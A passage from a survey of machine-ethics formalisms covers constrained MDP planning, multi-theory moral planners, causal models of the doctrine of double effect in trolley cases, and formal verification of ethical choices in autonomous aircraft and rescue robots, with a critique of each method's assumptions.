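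The constraint has the form "with a probability of at least λ, reach a target while avoiding certain states on the way". The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies it and then goes through the states one at a time:

1. Calculate, for every state, the probability x that the current policy meets the requirement from there.
2. For each action available in the state under review, average x over the states the action could lead to.
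3. Keep the actions whose average is at least λ. If the target is out of reach from this state, keep them all.
4. Among these, find the action with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if it improves on the current one.
5. Stop when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that this procedure ends at a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change of action in a single state can improve. There may still be a better policy that requires changing the actions in several states at once. The algorithm can explore for such policies by picking, with probability ε, a random action from those it kept, even if that action lowers the value.

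The proof assumes that every change preserves the constraint, but step 2 doesn't ensure this. Suppose a robot earns 10 points per step in a workshop and 1 at its charger, and must reach the charger with a probability of at least 0.9. Its first policy is to go to the charger. Staying in the workshop passes the test, because it leads back to the workshop, and from there the current policy is certain to reach the charger. Staying also earns more points, so the robot adopts it and never leaves. Recalculating the probability under the new policy before accepting a change would prevent this. Makarova and Abbas do check the final policy against the constraint in their experiments.

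They tested the algorithm on two small models and found the true best policy in each by trying them all.

| Model | Requirement | Best possible value | Value reached without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach s3, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | reach s2 without entering s3, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six-state grid | reach s2, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
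| Six-state grid | reach the goal without entering the hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum |

In the third case, the algorithm stops at a policy worth a third of the best one, in a world with only six states. Exploration helps, but not reliably. For the last requirement, Makarova and Abbas ran the algorithm 100 times at each level of exploration, and at the best level, ε = 0.4, it found the best policy in 42 runs. With less exploration it tends to get stuck, and with much more it never settles. They note that unlimited exploration would eventually reach the best policy, but that this is little better than trying every policy. The timed runs each took less than a sixth of a second, but this is little evidence about models too large to search exhaustively.

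### When moral theories disagree

So far the designer has known which rule the agent should follow. The Multi-Moral MDP, by Kolker and colleagues, allows for doubt about that too. It is an MDP with a fixed number of time steps, a set of moral theories, and a ranking of the theories that may include ties. Each theory has its own way of evaluating outcomes. A utilitarian theory can use numbers, for example, while an absolute ban on stealing needs only a record of whether a theft has occurred. A higher-ranked theory always takes priority over a lower one.

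To decide between theories of equal rank, Kolker and colleagues use an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards in each possible future. For every policy and every course of events it could produce, the planner builds an argument that the policy was right. An argument for another policy attacks it under a given theory if two conditions hold:

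- The other policy's outcome is better according to the theory.
- The other policy was also the better one in advance according to the theory.

The second condition protects people who took a sensible risk and were unlucky. A company that tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails has nothing to regret, even if it could have sold a successful beauty product. An attack also fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack. A policy's non-acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that are open to attack, and the planner chooses a policy with the lowest total.

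In the mine, blocking neither shaft scores 0, because blocking the right shaft would have saved one more miner but was the worse choice in advance. Blocking A scores 0.5, because if the miners turn out to be in B, the rescuers will wish they had blocked neither. The published formula, however, counts every attacking argument separately. Blocking neither has two possible outcomes, one for each shaft the miners might be in, so both attack blocking A and its score doubles to 1. The verdict is the same here, but in general the formula makes a policy's score depend on how finely the modeller divides its rivals' outcomes. The figures below count each theory once per outcome.

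Kolker and colleagues first describe a version of the insulin dilemma in which Hal must survive two hours until his next delivery. Each death counts as –10.

| Hal's policy | Both live | Only Hal dies | Only Carla dies | Both die | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin now | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | –5 |
| Wait both hours | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | –8.4 |

Hal takes the insulin if utilitarianism ranks above a ban on breaking the law, and waits if the ban ranks higher. If they rank equally, taking the insulin immediately scores 1, because every outcome is open to attack for breaking the law. Waiting for an hour and then taking it scores 1.16. Waiting for the full two hours scores 0.84, because it is open to attack only if Hal dies. Hal should therefore wait for the full two hours, the option with the lowest score.

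The experiment uses a more detailed and much more desperate version. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying every ten minutes without insulin, so his chance of surviving the wait is about one in 90 million. He has a 20% chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. Without her insulin, Carla has a 10% chance of dying every ten minutes. Hal can leave her a large sum, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost, or a small one, which has a 10% chance.

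| Theories and ranking | Verdict | Non-acceptability | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's equal | take | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Hal's welfare first | take | 0 | 66.4 |
| Carla's welfare first | wait at home | 0 | 53.0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | take | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation equal, Carla's welfare second | take and leave the large sum | 0.147 | 77.0 |

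Unlike in the two-hour version, the equal ban on stealing does not change the verdict, presumably because Hal is so likely to die or be arrested before he finds the insulin that relatively few courses of events include a theft. His prospects are poor under every policy, and stealing raises his expected score only from –10.2 to –8.9, while lowering Carla's from 0 to –1.1.

The planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, but the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner had to compare only eight policies using arguments. A policy can have exponentially many courses of events, and each needs its own argument, so Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory use to grow exponentially. They recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

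### What the numbers assume

All these methods except the Multi-Moral MDP put every outcome on a single scale, and averaging on that scale has moral consequences. Suppose that blocking neither shaft saved only five miners. At even odds, the calculation would then assign the same value to five certain survivors as to a coin toss for the lives of all ten, though many people would prefer one to the other. Like the weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single scale also lets enough small losses offset a large one. Kolker and colleagues note that if an injury counts as –10 and a death as –100, ten injuries are as bad as a death.

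Their own method ranks theories to avoid needing a common scale, but a similar problem arises between theories of equal rank because every attack counts the same, whatever it is about. In the two-hour version, the planner gave breaking the law the same weight as Hal's death, so a theft that was certain to happen outweighed an 84% chance that he would die.

The methods also need probabilities, for which the rescuers have no evidence. Deontic Action Model Logic counts all worlds equally, so the modeller sets the odds by choosing how to describe the mine. If the modeller divides shaft A into ten sections and leaves shaft B whole, ten of the eleven possible positions are in A. Blocking A then saves 9.1 miners on average, and the advice changes even though the rescuers have no new evidence. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work.

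In an MDP, the probabilities are part of the model, and both the drone's method and Makarova and Abbas's algorithm use them directly. If the wind is stronger than modelled, a policy that satisfies the 0.75 threshold in the model may violate it in flight. An MDP agent also always knows which state it is in. The mine therefore fits this format only if the modeller treats the miners' location as a chance event that happens after the rescuers choose. This makes no difference to a single choice, but it would matter if the rescuers could first send someone to look. Makarova and Abbas name models with hidden states as a next step.

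Finally, Makarova and Abbas state that they treat all other agents as part of the environment's chance behaviour. This works when other people's behaviour is stable and the designer has data on it, as with average traffic, but less well when they respond to what the agent is likely to do, like the selfish drivers who each relied on the other to stop. In the original insulin model, Carla could buy more insulin and had her own reasons for doing so or not. In the Multi-Moral MDP, she has no actions, only a 10% chance of dying every ten minutes, so the planner cannot evaluate whether Hal should ask her.

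## The runaway trolley: means, side effects and competing moral principles

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. In the lever case, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a footbridge above the track beside a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it, which will kill him. Both actions kill one person and save five, so the calculation used for the flooded mine recommends them equally strongly. Yet many people think it is acceptable to pull the lever but wrong to push the man.

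The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. It permits an action with both good and bad effects if the agent does not intend the bad effects or use them as a means to the good ones, and if the good outweighs the bad. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites experiments in which Marc Hauser and colleagues put trolley problems to a large number of people. The answers fitted the doctrine whatever the participants' backgrounds and ethical views.

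### Causal agency models

To apply the doctrine, a program needs to know what causes what. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that gives robots this information in a causal agency model. The model has six components, shown here for the lever case:

- A, the actions: pulling the lever (a1) and refraining (a2).
- C, the possible consequences: the one person dies (c1), and the five die (c2).
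- F, an equation for each consequence that makes it true or false: c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1. The equations may not form a loop.
- I, what the agent intends by each action. By pulling the lever, the bystander intends a1 and ¬c2.
- u, the utilities: –1 for c1, –5 for c2, +1 for ¬c1 and +5 for ¬c2.
- W, the options, each of which consists of exactly one action.

The program tests whether y caused z by intervention. It sets y to false, overriding y's own equation, and recalculates everything that depends on y. If y and z were both true before this change and z is now false, y was a but-for cause of z.

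The 2017 paper has no footbridge case, but *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models one for a planning program, and that version is easy to translate into equations. Let a1 be the push and let c1 mean that the man is lying dead on the track. Then c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬c1. The only difference from the lever case is that the fate of the five now depends on c1 rather than directly on a1.

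### Five conditions

HERA's version of the doctrine permits an action if it meets all five conditions in the table.

| Condition | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The act itself is good or neutral | met | depends on the label for pushing |
| 2. The agent intends nothing bad | met | met |
| 3. The agent intends something good | met (¬c2) | met (¬c2) |
| 4. Nothing bad is a cause of anything good | met: without c1, the five still live | not met: without c1, the five die |
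| 5. The act's consequences add up to more than zero | met (–1 + 5 = 4) | met (–1 + 5 = 4) |

In the planning paper, pushing has a utility of –1 and pulling has a utility of 0, so pushing also fails condition 1. But assigning those utilities presupposes that pushing is wrong, so only condition 4 explains the difference between the cases. Condition 5 has to be read loosely, because the published definition of a direct consequence covers only variables that become true. Read literally, it would count the one death but not the rescue.

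HERA also includes a utilitarian principle, which permits only the option with the highest total utility, and a Pareto principle, which rejects an option only if some alternative is no worse in any respect and better in at least one. A do-no-harm rule, taken from the planning paper, forbids an act if some harm would not have happened without it.

Two more dilemmas help distinguish these principles. In one, an overloaded boat will sink and all four people aboard will drown unless the crew throw the heaviest man into the sea. In the other, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy.

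| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Throw the man overboard | Lie to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Pareto | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Do no harm | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Double effect | permits | forbids | permits | forbids |

Lindner and colleagues report the verdicts on the lever, boat and lie for every principle except do no harm. The other verdicts follow from the definitions. Doing nothing is always wrong for the utilitarian and always acceptable under do no harm. The lie fails the doctrine of double effect because the means of getting Mr Smith to exercise is his false belief, which has a utility of –1.

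The boat verdict is surprising because even the do-no-harm rule permits throwing a man into the sea. He would have drowned anyway, so under the but-for test nobody caused his death.

### Proving it mechanically

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised the doctrine for a theorem prover. Their language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, describes events and their effects over time, and has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. Treating these operators as ordinary predicates in first-order logic can lead to false conclusions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which may be false.

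Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions resemble HERA's, but their prover infers the agent's intentions instead of reading them from a list. The agent knows its situation and believes, correctly, that it ought to save the people on the track, so the prover infers that it intends to save them. The net benefit must also exceed a set threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a requirement that the agent would rather not have had to act, but they leave it out of the formal version because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

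They also test for means differently. The program removes every formula that mentions a person or object involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then fails to occur, the bad effect was a means to it. The formula as printed keeps the formulae it should remove, but the explanation beside it is clear. In their scenarios the trolley threatens two people, and a third can die in their place. If the third person is removed, switching the track still saves the two, so the third person's death is not a means to saving them. In the footbridge case, removing the third person leaves nobody to push and the trolley hits the two, so the death is a means.

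| | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae describing the situation | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Testing for means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking the prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, but these are tiny problems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems later because first-order logic is undecidable. Their version also does not handle uncertainty.

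People accept some acts that use harm as a means, including one in Hauser's trolley problems. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to allow such acts as long as the agent does not intend the harm. In this formalisation, that amounts to dropping the test for means. Pushing the man fails only that test, so it would then be acceptable too.

Verifying somebody else's system is harder. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although both behave identically. A verifier therefore needs access to a system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a complete black box cannot be verified, because asking it what it intends means relying on its honesty.

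### Judging a whole plan

A planning program produces a sequence of actions, and judging each one separately can give the wrong result. A utilitarian who did so would reject a harmful first step even if it made a much larger benefit possible later. Lindner and colleagues therefore apply the principles to entire plans. Their models include the agent's actions and scheduled events, such as the trolley moving forward. To find out what a plan caused, the program reruns it with some actions or effects left out.

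| Principle | A plan is acceptable if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | linear time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any harm in the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have avoided any of that harm | PSPACE-complete |
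| No instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and no-instrumental-harm tests, has a good goal with nothing bad in it, and ends in a state with positive total utility | co-NP-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of ruling out all violations can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and planning itself is one of them. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete because they compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done.

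The tests for harm are hard because causes can combine. Suppose a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can see an object. The person can still see it if either source of light is removed, so the program has to try removing both. But removing every instance of an effect doesn't always show whether it matters. If the plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing one press changes whether the light ends up on or off, but removing both does not. The program may therefore have to check every subset of the effects, and a plan with twenty effects has more than a million subsets.

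The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must neither cause harm nor allow it through inaction, accepts no plan in either trolley case. The doctrine of double effect would also reject both options in the footbridge case, because pushing fails the test for means and doing nothing leads to a state worth 1 – 5 = –4, which fails the last condition. The 2017 paper mostly avoids this by treating the doctrine as inapplicable to refraining, although in one passage it calls refraining permissible. The planning research also appeared as a journal article in 2020, as listed in *Felix Lindner Publications*.

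### Turning a means into a side effect

The footbridge model combines two facts in c1, that the man is on the track and that he is dead. Only his being on the track stops the trolley. A modeller could reasonably use separate variables, b for his body being on the track and d for his death, with these equations:

b := a1, d := b, c2 := ¬b

If d were false, b would still be true and the five would still live, so the man's death is now a side effect. The means is his being on the track, and nobody has given that a negative utility. If pushing is neutral in itself, as pulling is, it meets all five conditions and the doctrine permits it, even though the event is the same as before. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so closely tied to the means that separating them seems like a trick.

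The test for plans is even easier to get around. In the published lever model, the trolley kills the man on the side track as a scheduled event, whereas in the footbridge model the push itself makes the man "dead on the track" before the trolley arrives. If a modeller changes the footbridge model so that the push only moves the man and the trolley kills him, none of the agent's own actions has the death as an effect. The test for means deletes effects only from those actions, so it detects no instrumental harm, and only the –1 for pushing still counts against the act.

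The boat model already separates the harm from the means, because the boat stays afloat when the man leaves it, whether or not he dies. Suppose he has the only lifebelt and the crew take it before throwing him in. Now they cause his death, since he would have survived the sinking. HERA would still permit this, because his death does not save the other three and the total is –1 + 3 = 2.

The problem persists in recent work. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restates the doctrine while discussing a smart home that would not evacuate. She writes that a bad consequence may not be a means to a good one, but her formula requires everything that a bad consequence causes to be bad as well. A neutral detail can therefore change the verdict. If a modeller adds a funeral for the man on the side track and gives it a utility of zero, pulling the lever becomes impermissible.

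One reply is that the split model is poor because it leaves out a harm. The trolley stops because it hits the man, and being hit by a trolley is a harm even apart from dying. If the model includes the impact and gives it a negative utility, the push fails condition 4 again. This reply seems right about the footbridge, but the designer needs a general rule for deciding which events to include and which to count as harms. Without one, the designer can too easily adjust the model until it gives the expected answer.

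Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is a better defence because it removes the man instead of one fact about him. Being dead and being on the track are both facts about the man, so separating them does not change the result. However, the test also counts some things as means when they are not. If a nurse catches a cold on her way to treat some patients, her cold counts as a means to their recovery, because without the nurse nobody would be treated. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their definition is far from perfect.

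A third approach is to include people in the model, which the 2017 version of HERA does not do explicitly. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) implements Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Its models record how actions causally affect people, so the verdict need not depend on which consequence is assigned a negative number. The approach should still work when b and d are separated, provided that the modeller records that being on the track affects the man. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their method does not handle one of Kant's own cases satisfactorily.

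All three replies rely on a person to build the model. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticises HERA because the agent cannot revise its causal graph when it learns something new. A robot with the wrong model of the footbridge would therefore keep reaching the same verdict.

### Agents with several principles

HERA's developers leave open which principle is correct. They argue that an action acceptable under several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate or ask for help when its principles conflict. But people may blame a robot more if it hesitates. Hanna Stellmach and Felix Lindner showed 80 people a video of a robot facing a dilemma. According to Lindner's summary, participants who did not already know the dilemma seemed to blame the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty.

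The principles can also lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. In one example, a robot has to choose between baking a cake and killing three people, but doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are good. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination. It then sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death, and treats each signal as four times as likely if it is accurate as if it is not. Under the utilitarian principle, the robot is then 80% confident that baking is permissible and 20% confident that killing is. The figures are 96% and 36% under the Pareto principle, under which either of two bad options can be permissible.

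In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) describe an agent that ranks its principles. The agent first forms beliefs and desires, then works out which actions are possible and which it wants. It then uses its values and moral rules to assess which actions are moral, and tests the actions against its principles. They call the values and rules a theory of the good, and the ranked principles a theory of the right.

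The example comes from Benjamin Constant, who used it against Kant. A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B wants no trouble with C and has two moral rules: to prevent murders and not to lie.

| Principle | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what some rule or desire supports | yes | yes | yes |
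| Avoid what any rule forbids | no | no | yes |
| Double effect | yes | no | yes |

B ranks double effect first and the ban on breaking rules second. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy double effect, and B chooses to refuse because refusing breaks no rule. But refusing satisfies all three principles, so B would choose it under any ranking, and the example does not show whether the ranking matters. If B could not refuse, it would choose telling the truth over lying under any ranking, and so hand A over to a murderer. Cointe and colleagues do not explain why telling the truth satisfies the doctrine of double effect.

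The same process lets agents judge each other. In a program based on Robin Hood, Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and considers it moral to give to the poor. He believes that Paul is the only poor person. No action satisfies his highest principle, which requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. Giving to Paul is the only action that satisfies his next principle, so he should do that.

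Little John, meanwhile, gives to Peter. Robin can judge him in three ways:

- In a blind judgment, Robin uses only his own beliefs and principles. Peter isn't poor as far as Robin knows, so he judges Little John unethical.
- In a partially informed judgment, Robin substitutes some of Little John's information for his own. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and once Robin adopts these beliefs he judges the gift ethical.
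- In a fully informed judgment, Robin also adopts Little John's desires, values and principles, and checks whether the action follows from them.

The distinction between a bad choice and a mistaken belief is useful, because people make it all the time. But the program is too strict, since it counts an action as ethical only if the judge would have selected it. If Little John had done nothing at all, Robin would have called him unethical as well. A fully informed judgment is too lenient, because an agent with terrible values passes as long as it acts on them consistently.

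In the later paper *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use these judgments to assess how ethically others behave, which can guide cooperation. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021), judging agents give feedback to learning agents that distribute energy in a simulated power grid. The learning agents adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed over time.

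## An unmanned aircraft in an emergency: proving that an agent picks the least unethical plan

An agent that ranks its principles sensibly can still act badly if its program contains a mistake. Regulators want evidence that the program has no such mistakes before they certify an aircraft to fly among people. Computer scientists had already used model checking to test whether the program controlling an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots. But a program that can only obey those rules won't break them to save a life, as a good human pilot would.

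In 2013, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype that can break the rules in an emergency, and checked how it chooses (*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*). In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), the same four researchers claim to have proved that their agent picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

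The prototype is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. A programmer also gives it a library of plans, each with three parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as a new belief that another aircraft is approaching head-on.
- The guard is a condition that must be true, for example that the agent's own aircraft is cruising.
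- The body lists what to do, such as adopting the goal of avoiding a collision.

The agent repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true, and carries out that plan's next step. Ordinary control software flies the aircraft, so the model checker only has to cover the agent's decisions. Established engineering tests can cover the flying.

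### Ethics as a fallback

Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical, since model checking has shown that they follow the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only when no ordinary plan applies, or when the agent has tried one and it isn't working. Then:

1. The agent sends an external planner its current goal and a list of ethical concerns relevant to the situation.
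2. The planner returns some new plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent ranks the plans by its own ethical policy and tries the best one.
4. If that plan fails, the agent crosses it off and tries the next best.

The agent doesn't send the planner its ranking of the concerns, so its policy stays private. In the prototype, the "planner" was a fixed list of options written for each scenario.

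An agent that considers ethics only as a fallback never checks whether something more important has come up while its ordinary plan is working. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes agents that can reconsider while carrying out a task. In its example, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch John, and on the way it passes near another victim, Sheila. One agent takes any detour that raises its score, which counts 100 points for each person rescued, 50 for each person aboard and –100 for each death, with deductions for time and danger. It fetches Sheila, and John's deadline passes. A "dutiful" agent accepts a detour only if it can still save John, so it fetches him first and then rescues a third victim, Max.

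The first agent is partly just short-sighted, because it calculates its score when Sheila comes aboard, before it has lost John. In simulations, the dutiful agents completed most of their assigned rescues and still helped other victims.

### The policy and the rule for comparing plans

An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow not-φ. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. In the general policy for the aircraft, the violations are, from least to most serious, damaging property, damaging the aircraft, harming animals and harming people.

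What counts as a violation depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air. For each phase of flight, the designers list concrete outcomes and give each a rank, written E(c, φ, i), where c is the phase, φ is the concern and i is the rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

To compare two plans, the agent counts how many concerns of the highest rank each one violates. The plan with fewer is more ethical. If the numbers are equal, the agent moves down to the next rank, and if they are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. (The first clause of the published definition contains a misprint that has a plan's worst violation compared with that same plan's violations.)

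Under this rule, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one. The rule also ignores probability and scale. A one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person counts the same as a certainty, and hitting ten people can count the same as hitting one.

### The brakes fail

An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Lights run along both sides of the runway, and an airport staff member has strayed onto the right-hand side. The planner returns three plans.

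| Plan | Concerns it may violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Carry straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

Carrying straight on is the worst plan because it alone violates a concern of rank 4. Of the other two plans, only turning right violates a concern of rank 3, so the agent turns left.

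Most people would agree with that choice, but the published program listing for this case reverses the ranks, making damage to the agent's own aircraft the most serious violation. An agent with those ranks would follow the same rule and fly straight into the manned aircraft. The reversal is presumably a slip, since another listing in the same paper has the ranks in the right order. A model checker would detect it only if whoever wrote the property to be checked used the intended ranking instead of the one in the program.

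### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues ran their checks on a different emergency. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. The intruder stays on a collision course. The agent has no ordinary plans left, and the planner offers three:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (φ1, rank 2).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks a rule about flying below 500 feet (φ2, rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (φ3, rank 3) and other aircraft (φ4, rank 4).
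- Return to base, which risks hitting other aircraft (φ4, rank 4).

The agent turns left. In the example, the intruder matches this turn too, so the agent returns to base.

The tool was AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which runs the agent program itself and explores every way the run could go. Here the intruder could appear or disappear at any time, and each plan could succeed or fail. One of the four properties checked was

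□(B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". If the chosen plan violates φ3, then every plan the agent has not yet tried violates φ3 or φ4. The other three formulas make similar statements about φ1, φ2 and φ4. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

The four formulas are weaker than the rule for comparing plans. If the left turn had failed and the agent wrongly chose the emergency landing over returning to base, all four formulas would still be true, because returning to base violates φ4, which is on every list. Dennis and colleagues say that more formulas of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

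Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes other ways the aircraft checks varied the options. One set of checks used unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns. Another kept the plans fixed but changed which were available, and confirmed that an aircraft low on fuel lands on a public road only if it has no empty field to land in.

AJPF tests what a program will do, whereas the model checker for the driving rules tested what a car ought to do, given the weights on its options. A successful proof shows that the program follows its policy in every case covered by the check, given its beliefs and the planner's labels, but not that the policy is right or the labels are accurate. If the planner fails to detect the person beside the runway, it will label the right turn only with damage to the aircraft. The agent will then rank turning right above turning left and run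 the person over, even though everything proved about it still holds.

### A robot that simulates consequences

A robot can produce its own labels by simulating what each action would lead to. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that simulates every available action and then filters the options before the robot chooses. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole. A robot should normally avoid bumping into people, but here a collision might stop the person from falling in. The engine scores each outcome 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine leaves the robot to choose among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it leaves only the actions that are least dangerous for the person.

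Winfield's team tried this with small physical robots, some of which stood in for people. When one of these was in danger, the rescuer robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended partly on which of the two moved first.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. The new version first keeps the actions with the lowest total score for the people, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest score for the robot. They placed it in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot can cross the grid in a single move, and two people each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

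| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the robot always reach its target? | yes, proved |
| Do the people never fall in? | not provable, since the hole can lie between the robot and a person |
| If the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, does it believe they never fall in? | yes, proved for both people |
| How likely is each person to fall in? | person 1 never does; person 2 falls in with probability 0.719 |

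The fourth result makes the third less reassuring. Person 2 usually falls in, but the proved property still holds because the robot has no safe path in those cases. It has none because it first heads for a far corner close to its target, before it can tell that anyone is in danger. The probabilities came from a second tool, the probabilistic model checker PRISM, and without them the proof would have made the robot look much better than it is.

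Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine on its own, with four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes (a person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person collides, the robot collides), which makes 65,536 cases. They proved, for example, that the engine chooses an action that lets a person fall into the hole only if every other action does so. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a position where every further move is harmful. It also always gives people priority over the robot, even when a slight inconvenience to a person would prevent the robot's destruction.

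### From the simulation to a working robot

A filter can only remove options, and sometimes none of the robot's options would help. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a planner that generates places where the robot could intercept a person heading for danger. A simulation predicts the outcome of each option, and a BDI program chooses between them. An "ethical black box" records the reasoning so that people can examine it afterwards.

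Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics: do not injure a person or allow one to come to harm, obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and protect yourself unless this conflicts with the first two. They knew that the laws are a poor guide in practice, since they give no way to choose when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. They report that in experiments with real robots, the controller made demonstrably correct ethical decisions and people could follow its reasoning. They call it the first such robot controller whose ethical reasoning anyone had formally verified.

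The proof covers only the part of the robot that chooses between tasks. AJPF presented it with two or three tasks and tried every combination of judgements about which task was better under each law. This verified that the robot chose a task that violated the third law only if all the alternatives violated the first or second. The check took as given the simulation's predictions, which rest on rough assumptions about how people will move. Bremner and colleagues aim to prove that an agent acts for the right reasons, since they accept that nobody can prove it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world.

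### When the stakeholders approve the wrong rules

One option is to have the people affected check the policy. Designers find out what these stakeholders value, write it down and ask them to approve it. A program that follows the approved values might then seem correct without further checks.

Dennis and Fisher argued against this in 2024 with the example of a smart home that applied the doctrine of double effect and would not evacuate its occupants. It is night, the house is on fire, and the home can turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Its model contains a few rules: the lights are on if the home turns them on; people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight; people leave if the home tells them to and they can see; and people are safe if they leave. Being safe is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth –1 because it uses electricity.

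The lights are slightly bad and are the means by which people get out, so the doctrine forbids the home from turning them on. The designers had not noticed this, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that stakeholders would have. The system's developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect. The same move made pushing the man off the footbridge acceptable.

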